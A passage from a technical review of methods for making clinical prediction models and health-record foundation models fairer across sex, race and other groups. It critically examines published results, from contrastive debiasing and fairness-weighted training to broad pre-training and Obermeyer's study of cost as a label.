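| Sex | Diagnoses | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sex | Procedure reports | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ethnicity | Diagnoses | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ethnicity | Procedure reports | −1.0 | 0.3 |

Hiding a random 20% of the sensitive numbers during training brought all four values to 0.2 or 0.3. But the scores were unstable even before debiasing. For ethnicity and procedure reports, the effect size was −0.4 with 20% of the data, 0.6 with 40%, 1.0 with 60% and −1.0 with 80%. Because the score can change sign with the amount of data, a change from −1.0 to 0.3 is weak evidence that debiasing worked. It is also unclear how the team calculated the similarities, since the phenotype vectors have 12 entries and cosine similarity requires vectors of equal length.

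Predicting the sensitive attribute from the vectors would be a more direct test. Before debiasing, the best classifiers identified sex with 70.2% accuracy and ethnicity with 86.3%, using only the sensitive numbers. Agarwal and colleagues do not report the same test after debiasing.

The Debias-CLR study tested whether the vectors could still predict a stay of more than seven days. The accuracy of the best classifier rose slightly, from 76.0% to 76.5% after debiasing for sex and from 83.6% to 84.2% after debiasing for ethnicity. In both cases the best classifier changed from a random forest to logistic regression, and the random forest's accuracy fell by more than two percentage points. The difference between the starting accuracies is puzzling, because both comparisons should use the same original vectors and task. The study did not compare these predictions between groups, so the evidence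 that Debias-CLR improves fairness comes only from the vectors.

### Synthetic counterparts trained with outcome labels

Wang, Pillai and colleagues (2024), in *FairEHR-CLP*, created a more detailed counterpart of each patient, with a new, randomly chosen sex, race, ethnicity, insurance type and age. For example, a 55-year-old white man with diabetes might become a 60-year-old Black woman with diabetes. A generative adversarial network, which learns to produce data that a second network cannot distinguish from real data, generated similar vital signs and laboratory results. A language model, Llama2-70b, paraphrased the notes.

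The contrastive loss pulls each real patient towards their counterpart and away from those of other patients. A further penalty keeps the synthetic vectors close to their average. The full objective is

$$L = \alpha L_{contrastive} + (1-\alpha) L_{prediction}$$

where $L_{prediction}$ is the error in predicting the outcome, and $\alpha = 0.6$ gave the best balance. Because both parts act together, FairEHR-CLP builds fairness into training for a particular task, not into pre-training.

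The team tested it on surgical patients aged 50 or over in three data sets: 46,933 from Stanford, 4,302 from MIMIC-III and 15,918 from MIMIC-IV. Using data from the 24 hours after surgery, they predicted delirium, opioid use disorder and readmission within 30 days. They measured fairness by the equalized-odds gap, averaged over five sensitive attributes. The table averages the results over all nine combinations of task and data set.

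| Method | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| FairEHR-CLP | 0.885 | 3.7 points |
| Classifier on general language-model vectors | 0.873 | 5.1 points |
| Model without demographic inputs | 0.837 | 3.2 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.827 | 4.6 points |
| Fair Patient Model | 0.820 | 4.6 points |

Leaving out demographic data gave the smallest gap in all nine combinations. FairEHR-CLP came close and was considerably more accurate, but its results varied. For delirium in MIMIC-IV, its gap of 6.1 points was the largest of all the methods, contrary to the paper's statement that it was always fairer than the language-model comparisons.

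The best evidence for the contrastive term comes from an experiment that removed it but kept the synthetic patients as extra training data. At Stanford, including the term reduced the gap for readmission from 1.6 points to 0.4 and raised AUROC from 0.846 to 0.878. Gaps for the other two tasks also fell by about one point, although for delirium the drop was not much larger than the variation between runs.

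The model predicted readmission at Stanford with an AUROC of 0.821 from demographic data alone (age, sex, race, ethnicity and insurance). This is surprisingly high and casts some doubt on the evaluation, because the cohort or the data preparation may have made the task artificially easy.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that poor synthetic data could limit the method. Changing age at random is particularly risky. If a 55-year-old gets an 85-year-old counterpart with the same laboratory results, the contrastive loss pulls their vectors together, which tends to remove information about age. The prediction loss favors keeping that information because age matters for the risk of delirium.

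The paper tests fairness using the model's predictions. Its only evidence about the patient vectors is a two-dimensional plot of 1,000 patients, in which racial groups overlap more when FairEHR-CLP is used. Such a plot can hide group differences that a classifier would find in the full vectors.

### Weighting notes, codes and demographics

FAME, which Hooman and colleagues compared with the Fair Patient Model, weights types of data differently, trying to give more influence to those whose errors are spread more evenly across groups. One network processes the demographic data, another the codes, laboratory results and vital signs, and a third the clinical notes. Each network produces a vector of 256 numbers.

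It measures this with the error distribution disparity index (EDDI), which Wang and colleagues introduced. For a subgroup $s$ with error rate $ER_s$, and an overall error rate $OER$, the index is

$$EDDI_s = \frac{ER_s - OER}{\max(OER,\, 1-OER)}$$

Suppose a model makes errors for 10% of men and 30% of women, and the groups are equally large. The overall error rate is 20%, so the two values are −0.125 and 0.125. The original formula averages them and gives zero, a perfect score. In fact, it gives zero for any two groups of equal size, whatever their error rates. Hooman and colleagues avoid this by squaring the values:

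$$EDDI_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sqrt{\sum_{s \in S} EDDI_s^2}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of subgroups. This gives 0.088 in the example. However, because the division is outside the square root, an attribute with more subgroups gets a lower score for deviations of the same size. With four subgroups that each deviate by 0.125, the index is only 0.063. The abstract of the conference version calls the method a root mean square, which would give 0.125 in both cases.

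The index also treats all errors alike. Groups with the same error rate get a perfect score even if one group's errors are mostly missed deaths and another's are mostly false alarms.

FAME starts with equal weights for the three data types and updates them after each pass through the data:

$$w_m^{new} = w_m^{old} + \gamma\left(\max_j EDDI_j - EDDI_m\right)$$

It then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose the index is 6% for demographics, 4% for structured data and 2% for notes. With the published setting of $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights move from 33.3% each to 32.4%, 33.3% and 34.3%. A further set of learned weights, or gate, scales individual entries of the combined vector. The training loss is

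$$L = L_{prediction} + \lambda L_{EDDI}$$

with $\lambda = 0.8$ in the best version. FAME therefore needs outcome labels, and its fairness term acts during task training.

FAME's method of calculating the index for each data type is questionable. It passes the vector through a small classifier whose weights stay fixed at their random starting values, so the predictions are essentially arbitrary and the index is a poor guide to whether notes or laboratory results would lead to fairer predictions. The loss is also a problem because it uses an error rate, which changes in jumps when a prediction crosses the cut-off and so gives training no useful gradient. The description of the loss does not mention a smooth substitute.

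The researchers tested FAME's predictions on the same MIMIC-III tasks as the Fair Patient Model, again averaging over age, ethnicity and insurance.

| Task | FAME: AUROC | Equalized-odds gap | EDDI | FairEHR-CLP: AUROC | Equalized-odds gap | EDDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.94 | 4.3% | 0.4% | 0.92 | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| Stay of seven days or more | 1.00 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.96 | 12.8% | 3.9% |
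| Mechanical ventilation | 0.84 | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.84 | 16.4% | 9.7% |

FAME had the smallest equalized-odds gap on every task. On ventilation, though, its EDDI, the measure it is meant to improve, was worse than that of the model without demographic inputs (1.3%) and adversarial debiasing (1.7%).

FAME's perfect AUROC for predicting a long stay makes the suspected leak of the outcome into the inputs almost certain. A model that makes no errors has no gaps in error rates, so the result provides no evidence of fairness. The paper also defines a long stay inconsistently, as at least seven days in one place and more than three days in another.

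Tests of FAME's parts do not support its central idea of weighting data types by fairness. For deaths, the equalized-odds gap was 6.9% when the three data types had equal weights and 7.0% with fairness-based weights but no gate. For ventilation, the same change raised the gap from 6.9% to 7.2%. The gaps fell, to 4.3% and 0.6%, only when fairness-based weights were combined with the gate. A model that used only notes predicted deaths almost as well as FAME, with an AUROC of 0.93 and a gap of 4.8%, so the notes may account for much of FAME's apparent success on this task.

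In this comparison, FairEHR-CLP had larger gaps than every other debiasing method, including the Fair Patient Model. In its own paper, it was usually fairer than those same methods. Neither ranking is reliable, because the tasks and patients differed and methods often do better when their developers test them.

*MultiFair* (2025) adjusts the training updates for different data types and groups as a medical classifier learns. It reports sensitivity gaps of 3.1 percentage points between the sexes and 1.7 between racial groups, with 95% confidence intervals, which the FAME results lack.

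### Synthetic patients and invariant features

Another approach is to look for features that predict an outcome in the same way for every group. Lu and Xu (2026), in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, trained a model to predict 30-day readmission, using one racial group at a time for training and three others for testing. Their data set covers diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals, with 76,099 records of white patients, 19,210 of African American patients, 2,037 of Hispanic patients and 641 of Asian patients.

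The method first creates synthetic patients with a diffusion model. Training adds random noise to real records over 1,000 steps and teaches a network to reverse the process. The network can then generate new records from pure noise. Lu and Xu guide it with a text prompt that describes the desired balance. But the generator is trained only on the chosen group, so it has no data on how the other groups differ.

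The researchers then train an encoder on real and synthetic patients. It splits each vector into parts intended to hold stable medical information, group-related variation, information about the outcome, and the features for the final prediction. An extra loss pulls real and synthetic vectors together:

$$L_{inv} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left\lVert z_i^{real} - z_j^{synthetic}\right\rVert^2$$

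This loss compares every real patient with every synthetic one, whether or not they are similar. Suppose the vector is a single number, 1 for patients who return to hospital and −1 for those who do not, with equal numbers of each. Even if the synthetic patients match the real ones exactly, the loss is 2. The loss reaches zero only if everyone has the same vector, which would make prediction impossible, so the prediction loss has to prevent this.

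The encoder learns from outcome labels and the alignment loss at the same time, so this is not fair pre-training in the strict sense. The researchers tested the fairness of the model's predictions by comparing the training group with the groups the model had not seen.

| Training group | Flag-rate gap: plain model | Full method | Equalized-odds gap: plain model | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
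| African American | 0.207 | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Asian | 0.231 | 0.081 | 0.205 | 0.069 |
| White | 0.219 | 0.073 | 0.191 | 0.061 |
| Hispanic | 0.202 | 0.067 | 0.184 | 0.055 |

These reductions are large, but they may mostly come from a change in how many patients the model flags. When the researchers trained on Hispanic patients and tested on white patients, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 83.7%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.583 to 0.589. The model ranked patients about as well as before, but many more of its scores fell on the correct side of the 0.5 cut-off. Early readmission is uncommon, so flagging fewer people raises accuracy, and it can also shrink the gaps between groups. A better cut-off for the plain model might have achieved much of this improvement.

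Across the 12 pairs of training and test groups, the full method improved AUROC over the plain model by 0 to 6.1 points. The comparison with rival methods is less informative because most of them had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance. When trained on Asian patients, some scored about 0.34 on white patients. Reversing those predictions would give 0.66, above the 0.536 of Lu and Xu's method. Such consistently reversed rankings suggest a problem in the setup.

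### A fairness term before the task is known

Among these methods for health records, only Debias-CLR applies its fairness step without outcome labels, but it was not tested for gaps in predictions. The closest example of a method with both a label-free fairness step and such a test comes from outside medicine. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a transformer called FairTFM on artificial tables. Each table has an outcome to predict and another column, picked at random, that serves as the sensitive attribute.

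As in adversarial debiasing, FairTFM trains one part of the network to predict the sensitive attribute and trains the shared encoder to make that prediction harder. A gradient reversal layer multiplies the training signal from the predicting part by −1 before it reaches the encoder, so researchers do not have to train a new adversary for each sensitive attribute.

Pre-training uses outcome labels only from artificial tasks. To apply the model to a real task, a user provides some labelled examples and marks the sensitive attribute. The model then makes predictions for new people without further training or being given their value for that attribute.

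On 132 tasks, mostly from US census data, FairTFM improved fairness measures by 32–75% over the strongest ordinary model of this type. Accuracy fell by 2–11%, though some of that may be due to FairTFM's lightweight network. Kenfack and colleagues tested both the predictions and the vectors, as did *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) for medical images. FairTFM shows that a fairness term in pre-training can make predictions fairer on tasks the model has never seen, but census tables lack the long histories and uneven testing that make hospital records difficult.

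## The argument that broad pre-training narrows group gaps without a fairness term

MOTOR, Comet and the other EHR foundation models described so far have no fairness term in their training. Some researchers think they do not need one, because a model trained on millions of varied patients should already serve small groups better than a model built for a single task. If that is right, hospitals would not need the weights, adversaries and synthetic patients of the earlier methods, or demographic labels for pre-training. Few developers have checked whether it is. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 EHR foundation models, only two of which were tested for fairness in their original papers.

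### Why breadth might help small groups

Suppose a hospital wants to predict kidney failure in people with lupus. Its labelled data include 5,000 White patients and 100 Black patients, and ten of the Black patients had kidney failure. A network trained only on these records must learn how kidney failure develops in Black patients from ten cases. During pre-training, a network can use the records of everyone who has had the relevant tests and drugs, with or without lupus, to learn what usually follows a fall in kidney function or a change of drug. A linear probe then has to fit only a few hundred values to the labelled data.

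Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024) add in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* that pre-training does not use the outcome labels, so it cannot learn their errors. They expect the resulting features to be "more generic, hence less biased".

Both arguments assume that an entry in the record means about the same thing in every group. Unequal testing and delayed diagnosis weaken that assumption. They also affect the codes that the network learns to predict, so pre-training without outcome labels does not remove their effects.

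The argument can be tested. If it is right, small groups should gain more from pre-training than large ones, and the advantage should be greatest when labels are scarce. The advantage should also disappear when the same network starts from random weights.

Sickle cell disease, which mostly affects Black people in the United States, shows why pre-training on many patients is attractive. Waxler and colleagues set aside a tenth of their 118 million patients for testing, and only 1,933 of those qualified for the task of predicting a sickle cell crisis. Comet reached an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.886 for the best model trained only for that task. But the gain of 0.027 was the same as for flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a much more common illness, so it does not suggest that pre-training helps rare conditions most.

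### The Columbia benchmark

Jeanselme and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for the argument. They pre-trained six foundation models from scratch on records of about 6.7 million patients from Columbia University's medical centre, and again on MIMIC-IV. Each model has about 120 million parameters and turns a patient's record into a vector of 768 numbers. CORE-BEHRT and CEHR-BERT learn to fill in hidden codes; CEHR-GPT, Llama and Mamba learn to predict the next event; and MOTOR learns to predict the time to future events. The figures here come from the 2026 version of their paper.

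The Columbia data has 14 prediction tasks. Three concern hospital stays: death, a stay of more than seven days, and readmission within 30 days. The other 11 are diagnoses, such as heart attack, type 2 diabetes and pancreatic cancer, in patients who already have risk factors for them. MIMIC-IV has six of the 14. For each task, the researchers trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 labelled records.

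They compared the probes with four conventional models that take a table of event counts and similar summaries as input. Two use logistic regression and two use boosted decision trees. The "best baseline" is whichever of the four did best on a given task.

The fairness measure is the largest difference in AUROC between a group and everyone else:

$$\Delta = \max_g \left|\text{AUROC}_g - \text{AUROC}_{\text{not } g}\right|$$

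The groups are defined by sex, race and healthcare use. For healthcare use, patients are split into thirds by how many days a year they had contact with the hospital. The detailed results for race compare Black and White patients. MIMIC-IV has no figures for healthcare use.

The researchers ranked the seven competitors from 1 (smallest gap) to 7 on each task and averaged the ranks. The table also gives the average AUROC and average gap.

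| Model | Columbia: fairness rank | AUROC | Gap | MIMIC-IV: fairness rank | AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTOR | 3.20 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 3.08 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Mamba | 3.32 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| CEHR-GPT | 3.71 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 3.58 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Llama | 3.80 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 3.67 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| CEHR-BERT | 3.90 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 3.67 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| CORE-BEHRT | 3.95 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 3.92 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
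| Best baseline | 6.12 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 6.33 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The other six models had an average rank of about 3.6 on both data sets. Their average would have been 3.5 if the baseline had come last every time, so the ranks mostly reflect the baseline's poor performance and are little help in judging which foundation model is fairest. The baseline's average gap in AUROC is roughly two to three times those of most foundation models.

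### Where the gaps are large

Averaging the published results for each task separates the three attributes at Columbia:

| | Sex | Race | Healthcare use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 0.106 | 0.129 | 0.181 |
| Foundation models | 0.048–0.073 | 0.047–0.095 | 0.069–0.124 |

The difference is largest for healthcare use. This is not surprising, because the baseline uses event counts, and a patient who rarely visits has mostly zeros in the table.

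Most of the baseline's disadvantage comes from the 11 diagnoses, where its average gap is 0.160, compared with 0.061 to 0.097 for the foundation models. On the three hospital outcomes, which have many more cases, the baseline's average gap is 0.059 and the foundation models' are 0.034 to 0.052. The foundation models have no advantage for readmission in MIMIC-IV, where their racial gaps are 0.052 to 0.066 and the baseline's is 0.058.

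The gaps for rare diagnoses are very uncertain. For coeliac disease at Columbia, racial gaps range from 0.078 to 0.419. The mean squared error of the predicted risks is about 0.001, which implies that about one record in a thousand is a case. A test set of at most 50,000 records would then contain at most about 50 cases. If Black patients made up 5.9% of those cases, their share of the whole database, they would account for about three. The gap measure also doesn't show which group does worse, so chance differences cannot cancel out when the researchers average over tasks.

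The results for long hospital stays support the argument better. MOTOR has an overall AUROC of 0.853 and a gap between the sexes of 0.058, compared with 0.829 and 0.101 for the baseline. If each overall figure lies about midway between the figures for women and men, the AUROC for the worse-served sex rose from about 0.78 to 0.82.

### Whether pre-training explains the difference

The benchmark's design does not separate the effect of pre-training from the effects of other differences between the models. The foundation models process events in order, while the baselines process summaries, and the classifiers differ too. Jeanselme and colleagues did not train any of the six networks from random weights. A transformer trained only on the labelled records might have had similarly small gaps.

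The results with fewer labels also fit the argument poorly. If pre-training narrows gaps by making up for missing labels, its advantage should shrink as labels become plentiful. With a small labelled training set at Columbia, the average gap was 0.13 for the baseline and 0.06 to 0.08 for the foundation models, almost the same as with the large set. In MIMIC-IV, the baseline's gap rose from 0.11 with few labels to 0.13 with many, while the foundation models' gaps hardly changed. Pre-training's advantage in accuracy does shrink, with MOTOR's lead in average AUROC at Columbia falling from 0.06 with few labels to 0.03 with many.

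It is also unclear which baseline the gaps describe. For heart attacks in MIMIC-IV, the baseline's reported gap between the sexes is 0.226, while no foundation model's exceeds 0.048. The best baseline, a boosted-tree model, has an overall AUROC of 0.795, close to the foundation models, so such a large gap would be odd. The two logistic regressions scored only 0.563 and 0.572, and one of them may have produced the reported gap. The standard errors in the Columbia results for heart attacks also suggest that the gap came from a weaker baseline. The error on the baseline's sex gap is 0.026, compared with 0.016 to 0.019 for the foundation models, although the best baseline's overall AUROC is about as precise as theirs. If some of the gaps came from weaker baselines, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of pre-training.

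A model can have small gaps and still predict poorly. CORE-BEHRT has the lowest AUROC in both data sets, well below the conventional baseline, yet its gaps are about half the baseline's. For fatty liver disease at Columbia, its AUROC is 0.636 and its gap between the sexes is 0.003. Llama has an AUROC of 0.729 and a gap of 0.040, so Llama probably predicts better for both sexes. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 in every group and therefore no gap. Poor prediction cannot fully explain the small gaps, because MOTOR also has small gaps and has the highest average AUROC. Each group's AUROC would settle the matter, but the published tables do not give it.

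Race is missing for 61.7% of Columbia's patients, and another 14.1% are recorded as "other". The racial comparison therefore covers a minority of patients, probably those with more contact with the hospital. In MIMIC-IV, race is missing for 44.5% of patients. Sex is almost always recorded, so the comparison by sex is more dependable.

The foundation models were also poorly calibrated when there were few labels. At Columbia, their predicted risks were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the baseline. With many labels, the error fell to 1 or 2 points for every model. The poor calibration matters because pre-training is expected to help mainly small groups with few labelled cases. The tables of group gaps cover only AUROC, so it remains unknown whether the errors in predicted risk are larger for some groups.

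### Comparisons that keep the network the same

Yfantidou and colleagues tested pre-training more directly. They trained the same small network, with three convolutional layers, to predict hospital deaths in MIMIC-III with and without contrastive pre-training. Five measures, including the ratio of flag rates and the ratio of missed cases between groups, deviated from equality by 0.24 on average without pre-training and 0.21 with it. The study describes this as a 13% improvement. The AUROC figures show where the changes occurred:

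| Patients | Without pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.839 | 0.829 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.831 |
| Black | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Asian | 0.811 | 0.813 |
| Hispanic | 0.955 | 0.937 |
| Medicaid | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| Self-paying | 0.983 | 0.944 |

The performance gap between Black and Hispanic patients narrowed from 0.193 to 0.178 only because the model became worse for Hispanic patients. It did not improve for Black patients or those on Medicaid. Without pre-training, the 95% interval for Black patients runs from 0.65 to 0.85, so none of these small changes is reliable.

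The benefit also depended on how the researchers fine-tuned the network. It was largest when they froze the middle layer and retrained the other two, and smaller when they froze more or fewer layers. The study's headline figure, a 30% improvement in fairness, comes from a different task, detecting depression from phone and activity data. Both models had an AUROC of about 0.53 on that task, barely better than chance, which leaves little room for gaps between groups.

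One result does support the idea that pre-training makes up for missing labels. When Yfantidou and colleagues limited the labelled data to 20 or fewer MIMIC-III patients per ethnic group, the two models were about equally unfair. From 40 patients per group upwards, the pre-trained model improved faster. But the data set has only 18,100 patients, so the experiment tests pre-training without labels and provides little evidence about broad pre-training.

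Patel, An and Chen (2026), in *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, instead of health records to predict heart failure in 187,694 high-risk patients. Of these patients, 77.9% were White, 9.8% Black and 3.0% Asian. The researchers compared ECG-FM, a model pre-trained on about 1.5 million unlabelled ECGs, with the same network trained from random weights and with ResNet1D, a much smaller supervised network. They measured accuracy with the C-index, which is like AUROC but takes the timing of the illness into account.

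| Model | C-index | Largest gap between racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet1D, supervised | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| ECG-FM, pre-trained | 0.791 | 0.028 |
| ECG-FM, random weights | 0.789 | 0.055 |

Pre-training halved the racial gap of the same network without lowering its accuracy. This supports the argument better than the Columbia ranks do, but Patel and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the design. They froze the pre-trained network and trained only a small part on top of it, but trained all of the randomly initialised one, so freezing alone might explain some of the difference. They also did not test whether the gaps differed significantly, and the Asian group had only about 400 cases of heart failure.

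The comparison with ResNet1D is less favourable to the pre-trained model. ResNet1D was the most accurate model in every racial group, so choosing the pre-trained one for its smaller gap would mean worse predictions for everybody. All three models did best for Black patients. For the gap to shrink by 0.022 while every group lost accuracy, the C-index for Black patients must have fallen by more than 0.022. The gap narrowed because predictions became less accurate for a minority group that already had a much higher rate of heart failure, 16.4% compared with 10.4% among White patients.

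### How much breadth matters

The Columbia benchmark provides little evidence that pre-training on more patients narrows the gaps. Jeanselme and colleagues pre-trained on about 4 million patients at Columbia and 292,000 in MIMIC-IV, yet the average gaps are slightly smaller in MIMIC-IV. The tasks and hospitals differ, so this comparison is weak evidence. But each model learned from a single medical centre, which was apparently enough to produce the pattern that the researchers attribute to large, diverse populations.

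Retinal photographs allow a cleaner test of how the choice of patients for pre-training affects a model. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* describes two models built in the same way, one pre-trained on 904,170 images from a British eye hospital and the other on the same number from a diabetes programme in Shanghai. Both performed competitively on data very different from their own. The remaining gaps were between age groups, while sex and ethnicity made little difference. If these results carried over to health records, a wider ethnic mix in pre-training would matter less than the argument suggests. However, health records depend on local habits, whereas retinal photographs look much the same in both countries.

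Jeanselme and colleagues found that those habits affect how well a model transfers between hospitals. They froze a Mamba model pre-trained at Stanford and trained linear probes on its vectors with Columbia's labels. Across the tasks, it did worse than both a Mamba model pre-trained at Columbia and the conventional baseline. Columbia's patients had recorded contact on an average of 118 days a year, compared with 29 in a public sample of Stanford's records, although Stanford's patients had about twice as many laboratory results. A model that has learned what a gap between visits means at Stanford could easily misinterpret one at Columbia. This is a problem for the argument, because a small hospital with few minority patients would have to use a model from elsewhere to benefit from broad pre-training. The test covered only one model and one pair of hospitals, and it did not measure group gaps.

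Pre-training can also miss rare patterns. For chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, which affects fewer than 1% of the patients in its task, the best baseline had an AUROC of 0.720 and the best foundation model 0.650. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that the pre-training loss may discard information about uncommon conditions. Fine-tuning did not reliably help, and it failed to improve either Llama or MOTOR on ischaemic stroke, another rare outcome. Pre-training could lose patterns specific to a small demographic group in the same way.

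### Subgroup results for other models

Yu and colleagues tested eight foundation models on MIMIC-IV with data from the first 24 hours in intensive care. They combined vectors from vital signs, X-rays and radiology reports and trained a logistic regression to predict death and stays longer than three days. Adding reports to the structured data raised the AUROC for death from 0.878 to 0.894, but gaps between groups remained. AUROC fell steadily with age and was lower for Hispanic patients when predicting death and for Asian patients when predicting long stays. The experiment compared types of data and did not compare fairness with and without pre-training.

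Pre-training on broad data from outside medicine is a poor substitute for training on relevant records. Moment, a general model pre-trained on 13 million time series, predicted death with an AUROC of 0.734, while a much simpler network trained on intensive-care stays reached 0.878. General models that process text and images, including GPT-4o mini, were also more accurate for some racial and age groups than for others.

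The clearest gain for a disadvantaged group was among women in a study of US veterans. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025) compared TransformEHR, a pre-trained model, with a combination of conventional models. Only 8% of the patients were women. AUROC rose from 0.566 to 0.616 for men and from 0.494 to 0.556 for women, so both sexes benefited and the gap narrowed slightly. But 0.556 is still close to chance, and only 561 of the veterans died by suicide within 180 days of discharge, few of whom can have been women. Adding social factors such as housing and legal problems raised the AUROC for women to 0.586, about half the gain from changing the model, and narrowed the gap by a further 0.001. TransformEHR's differences between racial groups were not statistically significant.

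Other studies report results by group without a comparable model that had no pre-training:

- *EHR2Path* (2025) reports broadly stable performance across patient groups in MIMIC-IV. Its score for predicting discharge diagnoses, however, was 0.43 for men and 0.51 for women, with 95% intervals that do not overlap.
- *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention*, which uses a transformer on UK records, gives an AUROC of 0.736 for men and 0.775 for women.

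Conventional models can have gaps just as small. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) trained boosted decision trees on MIMIC-IV without pre-training. The largest difference in AUROC was 0.011 between racial groups and 0.030 between types of insurance, though the overall AUROC was a modest 0.689.

Some gaps may have little to do with training, so broader pre-training would not necessarily narrow them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.868 across the age bands as the share of patients with the outcome rose from 27% to 60%. Over all subgroups, the correlation between AUROC and this share was −0.78. Older patients who survive often resemble those who die, which makes them harder for any model to rank.

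Pre-training can also improve performance for nearly every group without narrowing the gap between them. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) pre-trained chest X-ray models on synthetic images. On the MIMIC images, AUROC rose in seven of eight groups defined by sex and race, but the gap between the groups stayed at 0.149. For patients in those seven groups, the higher AUROC probably matters more than a smaller gap would, and reporting only the gap would have hidden it.

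Comet would be the natural test of the argument because its training data come from 310 health systems, whose US patients largely match the census. Waxler and colleagues plot Comet's AUROC by demographic group for five tasks, but they include no comparison model and leave a proper study of performance and calibration in subpopulations to future work. The training data are also less broad than the number of patients suggests, because adults needed two face-to-face visits within two years to be included, which excludes many people with the least access to care.

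## The argument for correcting data, labels and decisions instead

Fairness terms and broad pre-training both act before anyone has chosen a prediction task. Some researchers think this is too early, because whether a prediction is fair depends on the outcome it refers to, what staff do for the patients it flags, and how much harm a missed case or a false alarm causes. The team that pre-trains a model usually knows none of this. The same patient representation might help one hospital choose whom to phone after discharge and another decide who gets an intensive-care bed. These researchers would rather make a separate correction for each task, by changing its training records, its outcome label or the cut-off for acting on its predictions.

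### What pre-training cannot enforce without outcome labels

Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare patients who had the same outcome, so nobody can measure or enforce either one before outcome labels exist. A hospital that pre-trained a model in 2018 could not have made it satisfy equalized odds for COVID-19, because no patient had yet had the disease.

Developers could use labels for a common outcome, such as death, and hope that the correction carries over to others. In general it cannot. Suppose that 20% of group A and 10% of group B die, while 15% of both groups return to hospital within a month. Suppose also that the vectors satisfy equalized odds for death, whatever classifier someone builds on them. One such classifier flags 80% of the patients who die and 10% of the survivors, which comes to 24% of group A and 17% of group B. If the same flags also met equalized odds for readmission,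 with a true-positive rate $u$ and a false-positive rate $v$, the flagged share of each group would be

$$0.15u + 0.85v$$

This is a single number, so it cannot equal both 24% in one group and 17% in the other. The only way to avoid this problem is to use a vector that carries no information about death. A readmission team would build its own classifier, which might be fair, but the representation cannot guarantee it.

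Demographic parity needs no outcome labels, but it is the most contested fairness criterion in medicine. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) rejects it for clinical risk models and prefers criteria that require the same expected benefit for patients with the same outcome.

Even methods designed for demographic parity often train with one outcome label to keep the vectors useful. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) tested such methods on the Heritage Health claims. When a new task had little to do with the training label, their vectors could lead to larger parity gaps than an uncorrected model.

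### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known evidence for correcting labels comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The study examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

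The team compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The scores were well calibrated for cost but not for health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, perhaps because they found care harder to reach or trusted it less. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

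The researchers then trained three new models, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Black patients in this group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
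| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, so demographic parity, which selects the same share of each race, would have given them 11.9% of the places, fewer than the biased cost model did.

The researchers got a larger rise in the Black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%, by simulation rather than by retraining a model. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

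The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was likely because the new label included health, which is what the test measured. The count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it depends on diagnosis, so it probably also understates illness in people who rarely see a doctor, though to a lesser degree.

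Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

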